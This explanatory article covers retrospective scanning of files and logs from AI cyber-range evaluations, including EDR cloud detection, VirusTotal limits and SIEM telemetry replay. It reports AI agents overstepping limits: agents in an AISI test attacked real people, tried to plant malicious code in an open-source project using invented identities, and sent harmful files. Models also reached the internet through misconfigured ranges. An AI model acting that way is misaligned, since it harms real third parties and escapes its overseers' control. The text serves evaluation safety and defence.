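# Scanning files and logs from AI cyber range runs with live security services afterwards

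## Why artifacts from an isolated range are scanned afterwards

A retrospective scan means submitting saved files and logs to a live security service after the activity that produced them has ended. To test how well artificial intelligence can hack, evaluators give an AI agent (a language model that issues commands to a computer and acts on the results) a task inside a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Each attempt is a run. Evaluators often cut their ranges off from the internet, so a commercial security product inside the range loses the detection that happens on the vendor's servers. They can try to recover some of that detection by scanning the run's artifacts afterwards, which are the programs, scripts, memory images and logs it leaves behind.

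### Ranges and the defences they lack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, moved to ranges because its earlier tests didn't resemble real networks closely enough. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes the older format, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent breaks into a vulnerable server and returns a hidden string of text that a program can check automatically. A challenge is usually a few Linux containers that can all reach one another. A range adds firewalls between parts of the network, machines with different operating systems, false leads and a lot of tedious reconnaissance. AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines on physical servers, partly because containers made it hard to include Windows machines and realistic network monitoring. Ghanem wanted that monitoring so that testers could see whether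 an agent triggered it.

AISI's published range results mostly come from networks without active defences. The ranges in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) are small, undefended company networks in which the agent already has a foothold. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on which agents could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). A late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That result shows that the agent could get through the network, but not whether anybody would have noticed. AISI said it could not tell how such abilities would carry over to defended systems, and it planned to add active defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for test environments with active defenders, and Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026),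 writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judge that almost nothing is known about what attacking agents look like to a defender.

In a real company, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software would handle much of the detection. An EDR product monitors each machine and collects telemetry (time-stamped records of events such as processes starting and connections opening). When the telemetry looks suspicious, the product raises an alert, which records the activity for somebody to examine. It can also block the activity or isolate the machine. Antivirus software is narrower and mainly assesses files and the behaviour of running programs. Vendors commonly sell the two together. Microsoft's antivirus product is Defender Antivirus, and its EDR product is Defender for Endpoint.

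### What runs on the machine and what needs the vendor

Some detection works without an internet connection. Microsoft lists three kinds that Defender Antivirus performs on the machine itself: small machine-learning models, analysis of how programs behave, and antivirus rules that recognise common malware by general features. A product with an up-to-date set of these can stop a familiar attack tool on an isolated range.

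Cloud-delivered detection depends on a query, file or log reaching the vendor. In the simplest form, a reputation lookup, the product sends a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and the vendor reports whether it already knows the file. Larger machine-learning classifiers on the vendor's servers can classify a file from a description of it. If the description has too little detail, the vendor can take a copy of the file and detonate it, which means running it in a closed environment to watch what it does. The vendor can also compare data across customers. Microsoft's cloud models use signals from a very large network of sensors, so a file or an address that means little on one machine may match activity on many others.

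When a user downloads a program that Defender's local checks can't classify as safe or malicious, Defender sends a small package of metadata to Microsoft's cloud. This can include the file's hashes, size and signer, the process that launched it, the address it came from, and behaviour such as network connections or injection into another process. The cloud often returns an answer within milliseconds. Depending on the type of query, Defender either blocks the file from opening until the answer arrives or lets it open while the analysis continues.

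When the metadata is not enough for a verdict, Defender uses a feature called block at first sight. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* says that Defender locks the file and uploads a copy. Packt's technical handbook chapter *Block at first sight* says the lock lasts up to one minute. During that time, the cloud can scan the copy, detonate it and run it through further models. Defender then receives the verdict and either lets the file run or blocks it in all future encounters.

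If an administrator turns off sample submission, block at first sight also turns off and the cloud has only metadata. Even when it is on, the feature covers only files from the internet, which Windows recognises by a tag on the file. A program that an agent writes and compiles on a captured machine may never carry this tag, so even a fully connected product might let it start without first locking and uploading it. Microsoft notes, however, that a program's behaviour can also prompt a metadata query.

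Without a connection, the sequence stops at the local checks, and EDR loses more function than antivirus does. Another Packt handbook states that Defender for Endpoint's EDR functions are unsupported on completely air-gapped networks, which have no route to the internet even through an intermediary, because the product is built around the cloud. Miller (2023), in *Cloud is at the Core of Microsoft Defender Services*, calls the Defender services not useful to customers who cannot connect and points them to an older offline antimalware product instead. In a post about servers with faulty connections, Microsoft also warns that remote response sessions fail to start and that automated investigation and cloud-delivered protection may not work properly.

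Products differ in how much detection they lose offline. A test by AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory, comes close to measuring this loss. The laboratory scanned every sample offline and online, then ran whatever the scans had missed with the cloud available (*Malware Protection Test*, 2026). The March 2026 round covered 20 products and 10,000 recent malware samples (*Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026*, 2026). A MalwareTips forum user quotes figures showing that Panda, which depends heavily on the cloud, detected 56.1% of samples offline and 88.2% online, a difference of about 3,200 files (thread *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026*).

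Panda's protection rate rose to 99.17% once the laboratory ran the missed samples. The forum user credits the cloud with this gain too, but running a file also triggers local behavioural detection, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Panda's gap between offline and online detection also doesn't apply to other products. Some vendors design for offline use, and in January 2026 AV-Comparatives ran a certification for industrial systems in which products had to stop attacks entirely offline. The gap could also be different for code that an agent wrote an hour earlier than for malware already in circulation.

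### Why evaluators close the connection

An agent under test can run any code, and its task is to break into computer systems. As AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, evaluators usually run the agent's tool calls in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its access to outside systems. Until the summer of 2026, many evaluators still left internet access on for cyber tests because human attackers have it and agents use it to download tools.

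In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Investigators found that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

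In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

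This range was not isolated. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and had the developers' misuse filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a sealed range would hold, but it is good evidence of what an agent may do with an open connection during an ordinary test task. In response, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its tests, and could resume most evaluation. Internet access in a range now needs a specific justification.

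Other developers had trouble with ranges they believed were sealed. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. By October, Anthropic had disabled live web access for its internal evaluations and OpenAI had disabled it for the training of its most advanced models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI also considered live access unnecessary for "most evaluation".

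When testing the strongest models, evaluators have reason to seal the range completely, without even a link from the security product to its vendor. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, after an earlier breach, OpenAI reduced its models' routes to the internet but kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI then set AI agents to attack those services and found weaknesses in almost every one that gave limited internet access. A link to a security vendor is a similar connection, and it has to carry whole files out of the range if sample upload is to work. A narrow, well-guarded link may still be defensible for a less capable agent or a well-understood product, though some testers switch cloud protection off even where a connection exists.

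### Detection that stays inside the range

Evaluators can still detect attacks during a run in an isolated range, and several research groups use open-source tools that store and search everything locally. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI defender uses Wazuh, which collects logs and raises alerts; Velociraptor, which inspects and manages machines remotely; and the search engine Elasticsearch. *ZERO-APT* (2026) sends records from Sysmon, a Windows logging tool, to a similar log-search system, where a language model reads them alongside four fixed detection rules. None of these tools needs a security vendor's cloud, but the language model acting as defender may run on someone else's servers.

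*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) measured detection times in 20 experiments with AI attackers and AI defenders, in ranges equipped with the same three tools. The first detection came between 8 minutes and more than two hours after the attacker's first visible action, and in three experiments the defender never detected the attacker. Defenders detected most of the other attackers from their network scanning and repeated failed logins. In 8 of the 10 experiments on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor and used it to control other machines, which is one more reason to be wary of letting security software in a range connect to outside networks.

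Detections by the defences in the range are real and timestamped, and they are better evidence about those defences than any later scan. They provide little evidence about a commercial product, which has different rules, classifiers and customer data. A retrospective scan is meant to narrow that gap.

### The scan in five steps

The question for a retrospective scan is which of the agent's actions a connected commercial product would have caught, and how far into the run. The procedure has five steps:

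1. Save the artifacts before anyone resets the range's machines.
2. Label each one with its run, machine and time, and with the action that created or used it.
3. Submit copies to a live security service from a computer outside the range. The service may belong to one vendor or be a multiscanner such as VirusTotal, which checks a file with many vendors' engines, though a public upload can put new malware into other people's hands.
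4. Record the verdict, meaning what each engine or service returns, such as malicious or not flagged, together with the date and time of the scan.
5. Map the verdict back to the action, and work out whether an alert or a block at that moment would have changed what the agent could do next.

As of December 2026, no published AI evaluation appears to report all five steps as one procedure. The outline combines practices from related work. AV-Comparatives scans the same files offline and online, which shows how to separate local from cloud detection. Balassone and colleagues used a process similar to the saving, labelling and mapping steps. After each session, they collected the attacker's and defender's raw logs, had a language model turn them into a timeline of actions, and had a person check the timeline against the logs. Some machines in their ranges also had malware planted in advance to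 simulate earlier break-ins. An evaluator who scanned everything left on such a network without labelling it first would attribute the range builders' files to the agent.

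## What can be saved from a run and submitted later

Resetting a range erases its machines' disks and memory, so evaluators have to decide before the run starts what to collect. The simplest precaution is to copy every disk whole once the agent has stopped. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents investigate break-ins, stores ten finished ranges this way, as read-only disk snapshots. It also gives the investigating agent the alerts that a security product raised on the victim machine. But a snapshot holds only what was on the disk when it was taken, and much of what an attacker does leaves no trace there unless logging was already on.

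Some ranges, such as the commercial PRO Labs networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, don't let evaluators see inside the machines or install defensive agents on them. Evaluators can still save the files on the AI agent's own machine, the traffic that passes through that machine and the transcript of the AI agent's commands.

### Programs and scripts

A compiled program is the easiest artifact to submit. The evaluator copies it from the snapshot, and a live service can scan it with antivirus engines or run it in a sandbox. VirusTotal's private scanning service, for example, accepts Windows, Linux and macOS programs as well as documents, and analyses both the file and its behaviour when it runs. Services differ in who may see a submitted file.

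Attackers often delete their programs after use. Sysmon, which Microsoft now builds into Windows, can archive a copy of each file that a process deletes, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*. In a test described in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Sysmon and File Deletion*, Sysmon logged the deletion of a file that a wiping tool had first overwritten, but it archived nothing, and the original contents were already gone.

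A program file doesn't show which process started it, under which user account and with what options, or which addresses it contacted in the range. EDR products rely heavily on such details. For example, a remote-control program is probably routine if the IT department's deployment tool started it, but suggests a break-in if a web server did. A service that receives only the file can't tell these cases apart.

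Scripts are text files, so evaluators can save and submit them in the same way. Palo Alto Networks lists PowerShell, JavaScript, Python, Perl and Linux shell scripts among the files that customers can upload directly to WildFire, its cloud analysis service. On a live Windows machine, some scripts also go through a check that an upload cannot repeat. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how an application can request a scan of a script's content just before passing it to the interpreter. The antivirus program therefore examines the code that is about to run, which may differ from the saved file if the script builds or decodes part of itself as it runs.

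Microsoft notes that this interface doesn't currently support Python or Perl, so a later scan may flag a Python script that the live check would never have examined. A later scan may also miss a PowerShell script that the live check would have caught.

### Programs whose servers have gone

Many malicious programs do little on their own. A small first program may rely on a server for its next part or for the attacker's instructions. During a run, that server is usually a machine in the range that the agent controls. When a vendor runs the program in a sandbox a week later, the server no longer exists, and the sandbox could not have reached its private address anyway. The program may try to connect, fail and stop.

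Malware analysts face the same problem when criminals shut down their servers. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues, 2026) examines Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. Mirai stays dormant until its control server sends a command, so the researchers had a language model work out the control protocol from the program and write a stand-in server. On a closed network, this server reproduced 7 of Mirai's 10 attack types in full. The paper also describes RIoTMAN, an earlier system that improvised replies to running malware and got about 79% of 3,024 samples to start attacking or spreading.

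Detonation often yields little even with an internet connection. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) ran 6,835 malicious Windows programs in a connected sandbox, and only 1,793 (26%) produced enough activity to analyse. The rate varied widely between malware families. Of 65 samples of Vidar, which steals data, 61 were active enough, but none of the 200 samples of Phorpiex were. Andam and colleagues attribute the losses to programs that evaded the sandbox or exited early. They didn't measure how many were waiting for a dead server, so the study doesn't establish how much missing servers matter. Since most of these malicious programs produced too little activity to analyse, a quiet detonation is weak evidence that a program is harmless.

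Unlike malware analysts, evaluators had the missing server in their own range. They can save its disk, restart it, and run the program again in their own sandbox while recording what it does. They can also recover the next part from the server's disk or from captured traffic and submit it as a separate file. The vendor can then examine both parts but won't see that one fetched the other.

### Commands, memory images and network captures

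An agent can run code without saving it as a file, for instance by typing commands into PowerShell, the scripting shell built into Windows. If an administrator turns on script block logging before the session starts, PowerShell writes every block of code it processes to the Windows event log. Microsoft warns that these logs can contain passwords and offers a way to encrypt them. An evaluator who encrypts the logs must decrypt them before another service can read them.

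The agent's transcript is a second source, and on Linux machines it may be the only complete one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to preserve transcripts and network telemetry during cyber tests, mainly so that they quickly notice when an agent goes beyond its permitted targets. Evaluators can also take the text of commands from these records and scan it later. But if an evaluator pastes a command into a new file and submits it, the verdict applies to a file that never existed in the range. A live product would have encountered the command in a running process, along with the commands before and after it.

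A memory image is a copy of everything in a machine's working memory at one moment. In ranges built from virtual machines, the evaluator can easily save an image by pausing the machine and writing its memory to disk. The image may contain programs that were never on the disk, decrypted code and open connections. Multiscanners are built for individual files, so it is more practical to extract suspicious programs from the image with forensic software and submit those. Windows changes parts of a program when it loads it, so the extracted copy usually has a different hash from the original, and a reputation lookup on that hash will find nothing. The image also misses anything that ran and finished before the pause.

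A network capture stores the traffic itself, so tools can analyze it after the run. VirusTotal (2013) added a service that ran captures through the intrusion-detection programs Snort and Suricata and reported which rules matched. It also listed domain lookups and web requests, extracted files from the traffic, and linked them to existing scan reports. Evaluators who prefer to keep captures in-house can load them, along with Windows event logs, into Malcolm, a network-analysis suite from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

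Packet captures don't record which program opened a connection. Sysmon can record this, but Microsoft leaves the relevant event off by default because of its volume, so evaluators need to enable it before the run. Much of the traffic is encrypted, so captures show only its addresses, timing and size. Addresses inside the range are of little use to a vendor because no other customer has encountered them.

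### Attacks that leave no file to scan

Suppose an agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file on a web server, uses it to log in to a file server with a standard Windows remote-management tool, and copies the customer records. The agent has written no malware, and the only program it ran on the file server is a legitimate one from Microsoft. If the evaluator submits that program, every competent engine should report it as clean.

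Security agencies call this approach living off the land. NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) describes it as using tools already on a system instead of introducing malicious code. A file scan of such a run could find nothing even though a live product would have raised an alert. For instance, the network scanning and failed logins that exposed attackers in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues leave no malicious file.

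The evidence for these attacks is in process and login telemetry. Windows records logins in its security log. Sysmon adds process starts, with the full command line, the parent process and the program's hash. It also gives each process a unique identifier, which lets an analyst link later connections and file changes to that process. Evaluators should copy these logs during the run to a collector that the agent can't reach, since an agent with administrator rights may be able to stop the logging or erase the logs. Sysmon also records when its service stops, which helps analysts identify gaps in its log.

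Telemetry records the order of events and the user behind them, which a saved program doesn't, but it can't provide a history of normal activity on the network. In a company, an administrator's login from a web server may stand out because it has never happened before. If the evaluator built the range last month and no staff use it, there is little past activity to compare that login with.

### Replaying telemetry

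Telemetry replay means loading saved records into a log-analysis platform and running its detection rules over them. Such a platform is usually called a SIEM (security information and event management system). Google Security Operations, Microsoft Sentinel, Splunk Enterprise Security and Elastic Security are common examples. A replay goes as follows:

1. **Export.** The evaluator copies the logs from the range in their original format, together with records that give them meaning, such as which machine held which network address at what time.
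2. **Convert.** Each platform has its own data format. Google's *Understand rule detection delays* explains that its rules examine logs only after the platform has normalised them into a common model with standard field names. If the conversion drops the parent process, a rule that needs it can't match, and the outcome looks just like a missed attack. Evaluators can check for this by including a test record that ought to trigger a known rule.
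3. **Load.** The platform receives and indexes the records. According to Google's *Timestamp definitions*, rules typically run 5 to 10 minutes after a record arrives.
4. **Run the rules.** Some rules run automatically on arrival. For others the evaluator starts a historical search, which Google calls a retrohunt. Google's *Running a rule against historical data* describes it as running one selected rule over data already in the platform, by default over a period of one week.
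5. **Match alerts to actions.** The evaluator works out which of the agent's commands, if any, caused each alert.

Two recent studies of live products show how to match an attacker's steps to the events a security product records. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran an automated commercial attacker against an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender. After each attack they exported the attacker's own log, Defender's records and the event logs on each Windows machine. They included the Windows logs because some local events don't reliably reach Microsoft's cloud. They joined all three sources into one table and matched an attacker's step to a Defender event when both occurred on the same machine within a set time window. The window allowed for clock differences and for Defender delaying some events and merging others.

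*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tested tools for finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, matched detections to tests by process instead. It counted a detection only if it involved one of the test's starting processes or their descendants. This is more precise than a time window when several things happen at once on one machine. It fails when an agent uses a remote-management tool to move to another machine, because a system service there starts the new process, which therefore isn't a descendant of the test's processes. An evaluator of a multi-machine range would probably need both methods.

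### Event time and arrival time

Every replayed record has an event time, when the activity happened, and an arrival time, when the platform received the record. In normal use these are seconds or minutes apart. In a replay they may be weeks apart, and many detection rules then skip the record without an error message.

Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* shows how a Sentinel rule can miss an event that arrives two minutes late. The rule runs every five minutes and searches events from the last five minutes. The late event may not have arrived when the first search runs, and by the next search it is more than five minutes old, so the rule filters it out. Microsoft's fix is to search seven minutes of event time but accept only records that arrived in the last five, which catches the late event without raising two alerts for it. To do the same for a run from three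 weeks ago, an evaluator would have to extend the search to cover three weeks of event time.

Google's cut-offs for late data depend on the kind of rule, according to its *Understand rule replays and MTTD*. A simple rule about one event generally runs regardless of the event's age. Rules that examine a single event within a time window, or compare it with a data table, don't run on events that arrive seven or more days late. A rule that combines several events makes its last automatic pass about 4 hours after its first, or about 30 hours if the customer turns on an extra pass, and doesn't cover records that arrive later. An evaluator who loads a ten-day-old run and waits for alerts would therefore test mainly the simplest rules, and would need retrohunts to test the rules for multi-step attacks.

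Azure Monitor, the log service underlying Sentinel, replaces a record's event time with its arrival time if the record arrives more than two days after the event. A six-hour attack loaded in ten minutes would then appear to have taken ten minutes, with events in the order the files arrived. A rule that looks for twenty failed logins within 15 minutes could fire on logins that were spread over the whole run. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the original time in a separate field and rewriting the rules to use it.

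Other platforms let customers choose which time a rule uses. Splunk searches by event time by default, which can miss events that arrive late. For late data, it recommends searching by the time of indexing. In *Run detetion rules backwards*, a post on Elastic's user forum, arturo.mj describes uploading a machine's old logs for an investigation and getting no alerts. A reply suggests a setting that makes rules use a different timestamp. Searching by arrival time finds the late records, but it can put a whole run into a single search, which again distorts rules that count events.

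An evaluator could instead add the same interval to every event time in every source, so that the run appears to be happening now, and send the records at their original pace. This preserves the order and spacing of events and lets scheduled rules run normally, but it takes as long as the run did. The evaluator must also account for time zones, because Google treats a timestamp without a zone as UTC. A log written at 10:00 in New York in winter would therefore appear to be five hours old when it arrives.

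The time on a replayed alert can't show when a live product would have raised it, but an evaluator can estimate this roughly by adding the usual delay for that type of rule to the event time. Google says its single-event rules usually run within five minutes of a record's arrival, and rules that combine several events first run after one to two hours.

### Detections that imported logs can't trigger

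A replay tests a platform's rules, which are only part of a commercial defence. Antivirus products can scan running scripts and block processes only during the run itself. EDR vendors also run their own classifiers on data from their sensors. During the attacks by Prinos and Brush, Defender automatically restricted a user account that the attacker was using. Microsoft does not show customers the classifier behind such decisions, so an evaluator cannot run it on saved logs.

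Some rules can run on imported logs but need information the logs don't contain. Google's context-aware rules combine an event with information about the user or machine involved, such as a person's job or a computer's owner. The people running a range have to invent this information and load it, or the rules can't match. Google builds part of this context in batches that can take from 30 hours to several days, so a search on the day of loading may run before it is ready.

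The platform's threat intelligence also keeps changing. When Google's platform receives new intelligence from VirusTotal, it can re-evaluate old events and raise new alerts. Rules that check a list of known bad addresses or files use its newest version. A replay can therefore produce an alert based on something nobody knew on the day of the run, so evaluators should save the date of every search and the version of every rule.

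### The record for each artifact

The label on each artifact can be a short record, and evaluators can fill in most of it from Sysmon and the transcript.

| Field | Where it comes from | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Run and machine | The range's own configuration | Separates identical files from different attempts |
| Action number | The agent's numbered commands in the transcript | Places the artifact in the sequence of the attack |
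| Creation time | The log entry for the file's creation | Gives the earliest moment a scanner could have examined it |
| First execution time | The earliest process-start or script log entry for it | Gives the moment by which a block would have had to come |
| File fingerprint | A hash taken on saving, compared with the one logged at execution | Shows whether the saved file is the one that ran |
| Origin | The transcript, and any download mark on the file | Shows whether the agent wrote, altered or downloaded it |

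Creation time should come from the log because a program can change the creation date that Windows stores with a file. Sysmon has a separate event for such changes. EventSentry's *Event ID 11* lists the fields of Sysmon's file-creation event, which include the time, the process responsible, the path and the user, but no hash, so the evaluator has to get the hash elsewhere. EventSentry's *Event ID 15* describes another event, which records a downloaded file's hash and the mark that Windows browsers attach to downloads. Programs that fetch files without a browser may not leave this mark, so its absence doesn't prove that the agent wrote the file.

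Where a file came from affects how to read every later verdict on it. If the agent downloaded a well-known attack tool, vendors had probably seen the same file many times before the run. If it changed the tool slightly, the hash is new but much of the code is familiar. If it wrote the program from scratch, no vendor can have seen that exact file before.

Agents also rewrite their programs when something fails, often under the same file name. The disk snapshot holds only the final version, which may never have run, or may have run only after several earlier versions had already caused damage. Sysmon logs each overwrite but doesn't keep the old contents. Evaluators can often recover earlier versions of a script from the transcript, because the agent had to write out the text each time. Each version needs its own record and scan.

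## What a verdict says about a product in use

A security verdict on a saved program can come from three tests. A multiscanner checks the file with an engine supplied by the vendor. The vendor's installed product can scan the file before anyone opens it, and can also watch what the file does if someone runs it. Multiscanner verdicts are the easiest to collect, but they often differ from those of the installed product, which is what a company relies on.

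### Scanning a file and watching it run

Watching a file run usually adds a good deal of protection. In September 2025, AV-Comparatives tested 19 consumer products on 9,995 malware samples. On average, the products detected 93.1% by scanning offline and 98.0% by scanning online. The laboratory then ran the samples that the scans had missed, and the average protection rate rose to 99.92%, which means that products stopped about 24 of every 25 samples their online scans had missed. These were common samples that the laboratory had finished collecting a month earlier, so vendors had had time to study them, which they would not have had with a program that an agent had just written.

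*Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) reports similar results for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Of 20 samples, Bitdefender blocked 19 before they started and Malwarebytes blocked 17. Each product caught the remaining samples as they ran and reversed the damage.

A small test on Linux had the opposite result. In *Testing anti-virus in Linux*, Raffa and Sgandurra (2021) used a penetration-testing tool to create 24 files that give an attacker remote control of a machine. They scanned the files with four installed products, then ran the files on the protected machines. ESET's product flagged ten files in the scan but prevented only four of those from running. Comodo's flagged two and stopped neither. No product stopped a file it had missed in the scan. An evaluator therefore can't assume a product will stop everything it flags, especially on the Linux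 machines in a range.

### Why VirusTotal's engines differ from the products

VirusTotal calls it a bad idea to use its service to compare antivirus products. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* gives three reasons:

- The engines are command-line versions, which may lack the behavioural analysis and firewall of a desktop product.
- Some engines come from products that guard the edge of a network. These can be more aggressive, because false alarms are less visible there than on somebody's desktop.
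- Some vendors choose a different sensitivity for VirusTotal from the one their customers get by default.

On another help page, VirusTotal adds that vendors often give these engines stronger heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious files), cloud access, or beta signatures. An engine set up this way may flag a file that the commercial product would let through.

A customer's product can also flag a file that the vendor's VirusTotal engine appears to miss. Randy Abrams, an independent security analyst, explained in a 2017 paper for Virus Bulletin that vendors sometimes hide a detection from multiscanners because malware authors use these services to check whether their programs are detected.

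An installed product can also use information that a multiscanner doesn't have. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) points out that mail and web filters often block malware based only on the reputation of the sender or website. It also describes Vawtrak, a program for stealing banking details that arrived inside three layers of other programs. An engine could miss the outer layer, but an installed product could still stop Vawtrak itself. Reputation would probably help less against a program that an agent compiled inside the range.

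In a post first written in 2007, VirusTotal (2012) said that a fair comparison of desktop products would require running each sample from a representative collection of working malware on real machines with each product installed. VirusTotal wrote the post after a news story used a scan of one piece of malicious code to claim that one product had outperformed 32 rivals.

### The comparison of 36 products

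The most detailed comparison of VirusTotal engines with desktop products dates from 2019. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared the two for 36 vendors. The researchers wanted files that no engine had seen but that they knew for certain to be malicious or benign.

The researchers made the malicious files by processing four known ransomware programs with two commercial tools that scramble a program's code. Legitimate companies use such tools to protect their software from copying. The researchers ran every new file to confirm that it still worked as ransomware. They also processed two harmless programs with the same tools, and built 156 ordinary programs from source code without scrambling them.

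They installed each desktop product on its own Windows 10 virtual machine, updated it and disconnected the machine from the internet. They scanned all the files on four days, using fresh machines each time, and compared the results with those of the same vendor's engine on VirusTotal. The disagreement rate is the share of files in the set on which the two gave different results.

| Set | Files | Average disagreement |
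|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, first tool | 60 | 25.4% |
| Ransomware, second tool | 60 | 29.2% |
| Harmless programs, same two tools | 80 | 23.4% |
| Harmless programs, not scrambled | 156 | 0% |

On average, a vendor's desktop product and its VirusTotal engine disagreed on about 15 of the 60 files in the first ransomware set. For each of ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360, the two disagreed on more than 90% of the files, because the VirusTotal engine detected most of them and the desktop product detected none.

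For 25 of the 36 vendors, the VirusTotal engine had higher recall than the desktop product, meaning it flagged a larger share of the malicious files. The desktop product had higher precision for 26 vendors, meaning a larger share of the files it flagged were malicious.

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the scans with the machines online. The results stayed the same for 23 products and changed for 13. Nine of those 13 caught more malware, and seven had lower precision. The connection brought the desktop results closer to VirusTotal's, but the desktop products still caught less malware and raised fewer false alarms.

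Because this study used new files, it is more relevant to agent-written programs than most antivirus tests are. However, all 120 malicious files came from four ransomware programs, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 unrelated samples would be. The researchers also compared only scans and didn't test whether the products would have stopped the ransomware once it began encrypting files.

### Why other studies found the opposite

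An older study, *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (Algaith, Gashi and colleagues, 2016), found a difference in the same direction as Zhu and colleagues did. The researchers used 3,605 malware samples that they had caught in late 2013 on machines set up to attract attacks. For seven of nine vendors, the VirusTotal engine detected more than the full product. The overall difference was small, with the full products missing malware in 1.5% of scans and the VirusTotal engines in 1.3%.

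Individual vendors differed more. The first time each version scanned a sample, McAfee's full product missed 195 samples and its VirusTotal engine missed 67. AVG's full product missed only 2, while its VirusTotal engine missed 62. McAfee's full product began detecting some samples up to 23 days later than its VirusTotal engine. Algaith and colleagues suspect that vendors test new signatures on VirusTotal before giving them to customers.

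*A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* (2022) found the opposite, that VirusTotal engines generally detected less malware than the desktop products. It attributed this mainly to the engines not using cloud-based detection.

Both findings can be right, because aggressive settings raise detection on VirusTotal and the vendor's cloud raises it on the desktop. Zhu and colleagues ran their main comparison without the cloud, and aggressive heuristics tend to flag scrambled code. A connected product has a larger advantage when its vendor's cloud already has information about the malware. The balance can also change from year to year as vendors alter their VirusTotal engines.

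How closely a VirusTotal verdict matches the installed product's depends on the vendor and the type of file. *Maat* (2020) reports that Bitdefender's VirusTotal engine detected none of a sample of malicious Android apps, while its app from the Google Play store detected 70% of them. VirusTotal was running a different version of the software. By contrast, when Raffa and Sgandurra scanned 4,000 malicious Linux files with four installed products and their VirusTotal counterparts, detection rates differed by at most 1.9%.

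No direct comparison appears to have been published since 2022, and these results vary too much to give a general way to convert VirusTotal verdicts into those of installed products. Evaluators who care about a particular product could measure the difference by scanning some of the run's files with both the VirusTotal version and the installed one on the same day. Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) did something similar in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*. Because VirusTotal's versions might differ from customers' products, they checked their findings by running some of the products locally.

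### Results that are not verdicts

An engine that doesn't flag a file may not have examined it. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) counts 76 engines on VirusTotal and lists the results they can return. "Undetected" is one, but an engine can also time out, fail or report that it doesn't support the file type. Evaluators should calculate the detection rate only from engines that examined the file. If only 40 of 70 engines examined a script and 4 flagged it, the rate is 10%, not 6%.

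Unsupported file types matter because agents write many scripts. Botacin and colleagues found that antivirus engines detected malicious scripts and other interpreted files less often than ordinary Windows programs. They suggest that engines concentrate on the standard program formats and that some don't read the others. A low detection rate for a run's scripts may therefore reflect the engines' general weakness with scripts and have little to do with the agent's skill.

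A file may be malicious even when every engine has examined it and found nothing. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), which describes a large collection of macOS malware, reports that some samples with no detections were later linked to malicious behaviour. Its method therefore requires separate evidence that an undetected program is trustworthy before marking it as probably harmless.

### False alarms and harmless controls

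A flag can also be a false alarm. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, about three quarters of the VirusTotal engines flagged at least some of the harmless programs that had gone through the scrambling tools, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on the unscrambled harmless programs.

Engines from AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec were among those that flagged most of the ransomware and most of the scrambled harmless files. Zhu and colleagues think such engines treat scrambling itself as a sign of malware. Kaspersky, Jiangmin and Zillya detected most of the ransomware with relatively few false alarms, so it was possible to tell ransomware from scrambled harmless files.

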